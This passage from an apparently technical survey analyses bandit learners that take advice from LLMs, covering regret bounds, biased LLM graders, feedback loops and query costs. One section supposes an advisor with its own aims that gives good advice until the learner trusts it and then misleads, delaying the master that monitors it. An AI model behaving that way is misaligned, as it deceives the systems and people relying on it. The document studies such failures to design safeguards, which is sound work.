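### Why the mentor can't be the LLM in question

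These methods treat an action as safe if the mentor takes it, so if the mentor sometimes takes fatal actions, the learner will copy them. Plaut and colleagues say that their guarantee is only relative to the mentor, and that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe. Suppose an LLM mentor has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A learner could carry the same risk and still do no worse than this mentor.

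The methods therefore assume reliability that a designer can't take for granted when adding an LLM of unknown quality. They are still useful if the LLM proposes actions and a trusted person decides on unfamiliar ones, but then the safety comes from the person.

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a human expert as the advisor in an ordinary contextual bandit. As in LIBRA, the learner plays the advisor's arm whenever the confidence width of its own choice reaches a threshold. As long as its confidence ranges are valid, it therefore never loses more than the threshold in a round when it acts alone. This limits harm during the run, which an ordinary regret bound doesn't do.

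Unlike LIBRA, MixUCB treats the expert's choice as evidence about the rewards. It assumes the expert picks each arm with a probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is the arm's mean reward and α now measures how rational the expert is. Su and colleagues explain that without such evidence the confidence ranges might never shrink and the learner might keep asking forever, as LIBRA does in the example of A and B. With it, they prove a bound on the number of questions that hardly grows with T. Their proof assumes that the ranges stay valid, which is doubtful when the learner doesn't see the reward of the expert's arm, because the expert's choices can show that A has a higher mean reward than B but not how large either mean is.

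The same assumption makes a misleading LLM more dangerous. With α = 1, an expert names A about 60% of the time, so the chance that it names B 20 times in a row is about one in 85 million. If an LLM names B 20 times in a row, the learner would therefore conclude that B pays more than A, when the right conclusion is that the LLM doesn't fit the model.

Even an honest expert must be very good for the guarantee to hold. Su and colleagues show that MixUCB's regret bound is no worse than LinUCB's if the expert loses at most about d/√T a round. For A and B over 10,000 rounds, d is 2 and the limit is 0.02, so the expert must name A at least 95% of the time. The expert with α = 1 loses 0.16 a round, which raises MixUCB's bound to 400, compared with 200 for LinUCB, leaving out constants and logarithms.

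Their simulation with an expert of this kind agrees with the theory. Two versions of MixUCB learned from the expert's choices, and both earned less total reward than LinUCB over 300 rounds. A third version, whose expert revealed the true mean reward of every arm, earned more than LinUCB. All three avoided the very low rewards that LinUCB, acting alone, received early on.

### Rewards that don't fit the model

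Most of the guarantees so far assume that each arm's average reward stays fixed. Suppose A pays 0.9 for 5,000 rounds and then drops to 0.3. UCB1 has already pulled A more than 4,900 times, and the old rewards keep A's recorded average high. In the remaining 5,000 rounds, UCB1 pulls B only about 620 times and loses about 880. An advised learner could therefore match UCB1 and still do badly.

A learner that discounts old rewards would detect the change sooner, but it would have to keep exploring even when nothing changes. Protection against arbitrary changes also adds regret in conservative bandits. Wu and colleagues give a version in which an adversary controls every arm's rewards except the default's, which stay fixed. The added regret is of order K/(αμ₀)² instead of K/(αμ₀). With one alternative arm, a default reward of 0.5 and α = 10%, that is 400 instead of 20, ignoring logarithmic factors.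 They leave open whether this increase is necessary.

The reward model can also have the wrong form. LinUCB assumes that rewards rise or fall steadily with each feature. Suppose treatment A works for 90% of middle-aged patients but only 10% of the young and the old, and B works for half of everyone. If the three groups are equally large and evenly spaced in age, the best straight line for A is flat at 0.37, below B's 0.5. The learner therefore settles on B for everyone and has an average of 0.4 fewer successes per middle-aged patient than it would with A, or about 1,300 fewer over 10,000 rounds.

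This weakens every design that consults the LLM only when the learner's uncertainty is high. The confidence width measures uncertainty about the model's weights, assuming the model has the right form. It keeps shrinking as data arrive, so the learner stops consulting the LLM even though its own predictions for middle-aged patients are badly wrong.

Su and colleagues saw a severe case of this when the learner had to classify medical images from the MedNIST dataset. A linear model of rewards, fitted with all the data in hindsight, earned only about 10% as much as a linear classifier. LinUCB also did poorly, but the versions of MixUCB that learned from an expert's choices did much better. The expert always gave the correct class, however, so the test shows that good advice can make up for a poor reward model, but not what happens when the advice is wrong too.

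Designers also often replace the constants in a theorem with smaller ones, because the proven margins are so wide. Suppose a designer cuts UCB1's margin to a tenth. With rewards of 0 or 1, there is a 5% chance that A fails on its first pull and B succeeds. A's index then stays below 0.5 until about round 270,000, so in a 10,000-round run the learner nearly always stays with B to the end. This failure alone adds about 200 to the average regret, more than four times UCB1's total with the full margin. Su and colleagues chose their thresholds and confidence settings separately for each dataset, which a designer with a new service can't do in advance.

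### When the LLM grades the outcomes

Services increasingly use LLMs to judge whether an answer was good. If the LLM that gives advice also supplies the rewards, its errors can affect the rewards that the algorithm uses to detect bad advice.

Suppose an LLM grader gives A an average score of 0.1 instead of 0.9 and correctly gives B an average of 0.5. UCB1 then pulls A about 94 times in 10,000 rounds and B the rest, losing about 3,960 in true reward compared with always pulling A. The scoring errors total only about 75, because they occur only when A is pulled. A small total error can therefore cause a large loss when it affects the arm that the learner would otherwise choose.

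No learner can avoid such losses entirely. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies feedback whose total deviation from the truth over a run is at most ω, and proves that any learner's regret can grow in proportion to ω. In the proof, the feedback makes two options look equally good although one is better. If they differ by 0.1 and the feedback hides this for 10,000 rounds, ω is 1,000. The learner can't tell which option is better, so in one of the two possible cases it chooses wrongly at least half the time and loses at least 500.

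As with a warm start, grading errors do harm mainly when they change the ranking of the arms, for example because the LLM prefers answers in its own style. Such errors also remove the protection that the baseline provides. UCB1 loses 46 with true rewards and about 3,960 with the LLM's scores. If a designer runs an advised and an unadvised learner side by side, both learners and the master that chooses between them receive the same scores. The master would drop a learner that pulled A, because that learner's recorded rewards would be low. A proof that the advised learner does no worse than the baseline would still hold for the recorded scores, but not necessarily for the number of satisfied customers.

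The best available response is to measure some outcomes without the LLM. About 185 ratings from randomly chosen customers who received A would be enough to estimate A's true average rating to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This works only if the learner keeps giving A to some customers.

### When past choices change the feedback

An LLM can also influence rewards indirectly. If its suggestions determine what users see first, users may get used to that kind of answer and rate it more highly.

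*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies this kind of feedback loop in hiring, where people hired earlier sit on later committees and tend to favour candidates like themselves. In the model, each arm has a fixed true mean reward, but its average observed reward is that mean multiplied by a weight that rises with the arm's share of past choices.

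In the simplest version, each option's weight equals its share of past choices. If A has a 30% share and B has 70%, A's observed average is 0.27 and B's is 0.35. B looks better whenever A's share is below about 36%, and each further pull of B increases its apparent advantage. A warm start that gives B most of the early rounds can therefore make a false recommendation look correct.

Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can lose a constant amount per round in such a setting. In their simulations with true means of 0.4 and 0.6, a strong initial bias towards the worse arm made UCB more likely to choose that arm than the better one over 20,000 rounds. Knowing the bias exactly doesn't solve the problem, because dividing each observed reward by its weight multiplies the variance by 10,000 for an arm with a weight of 0.01.

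They solve this by giving every remaining arm equal turns and dropping an arm only when its observed average is clearly lower. Equal turns make the weights nearly equal, so the observed ranking comes to match the true one. The regret again grows only like ln T, but with a large factor. With two arms and a weight equal to the share, the bound is 900 times the usual one, apart from constants. The method also depends on the model of the bias. If an LLM grader always favours its own suggestion, equal turns won't remove the error. Faw and colleagues note that no learner can succeed without some assumption about how the feedback relates to the truth.

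An LLM that writes the options causes a different problem. If it never includes A, the learner can have zero regret against the best option on the list and still lose 0.4 a round compared with choosing A. A baseline that chooses from the same list has the same loss. Including options from another source, such as the answers staff used before, would at least keep the old standard available.

### An advisor that is right until the learner trusts it

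In several designs, the learner judges an advisor by its record. That works if the quality of the advice is stable, but an advisor with its own aims could give good advice until the learner relied on it, then give bad advice.

In the earlier example of regret balancing, with claims of √n and 4√n, the master lost about 600 before dropping the advised learner when the LLM always named B. Now suppose the LLM names A for 10,000 rounds and then switches to B. The early rounds keep the advised learner's average high, so the master takes about 4,900 more rounds to drop it and loses about 1,840 by then. An update by the provider could have the same effect without any bad intent.

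Counting only recent results, as in the calibration-gated design, would reveal a change in the quality of the advice faster, but it would also let the advisor regain trust after a short run of good advice. A fixed cap on the number of advised rounds is safer because it limits the loss no matter when the bad advice comes. This limit still holds only if the advisor can't alter the rewards.

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated Thompson sampling with data from two kinds of unreliable expert. Data from an expert who chose mostly at random among the wrong actions gave no improvement in the worst case. Data from an adversarial expert, which pointed to an environment other than the real one, could raise regret above the level of a learner without expert data.

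An opponent that adapts to the learner also limits what any learner can achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human who knows the current goal and an assistant who has to infer it from the human's actions. If nature can choose goals in response to the pair's behavior, and there are more possible goals than human actions, then on some problems every learning algorithm loses a fixed share of the reward. With two human actions, the loss over T rounds is at least T/6, or about 1,670 over 10,000 rounds. The paper's positive results therefore assume that nature doesn't react to the pair. A guarantee for advised bandits that rests on a similar assumption wouldn't cover an advisor that reacts to the learner.

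### Queries and delay

Regret usually doesn't include the cost of advice. LIBRA with a perfect advisor has no regret on A and B, but it calls the LLM in each of a million rounds. If each call costs the equivalent of 0.0001 satisfied customers, the calls cost as much as losing 100 satisfied customers, nearly three times as many as GLRB loses without an LLM.

Some analyses include this cost. Su and colleagues note that a designer can add the price of a question to the expert's average loss. For A and B over 10,000 rounds, MixUCB's bound is then no worse than LinUCB's only if this sum stays below about 0.02. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* bounds a form of regret that counts both mistaken decisions about whether to buy an answer and errors the learner makes while learning to correct the answers. It assumes that the best correction for each expert follows a fixed linear rule, which could stop being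 true when an LLM is updated.

Delay also matters, because many rewards that designers care about arrive late. A clinic, for example, may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked. Suppose each result arrives 500 rounds after the choice. A learner without advice that splits those rounds evenly between A and B loses 100 before it sees any result, more than twice UCB1's total regret without delay. Following an LLM that names A would prevent that loss. Following one that names B would raise it to 200, and no learner that relies on rewards could detect the error during those rounds.
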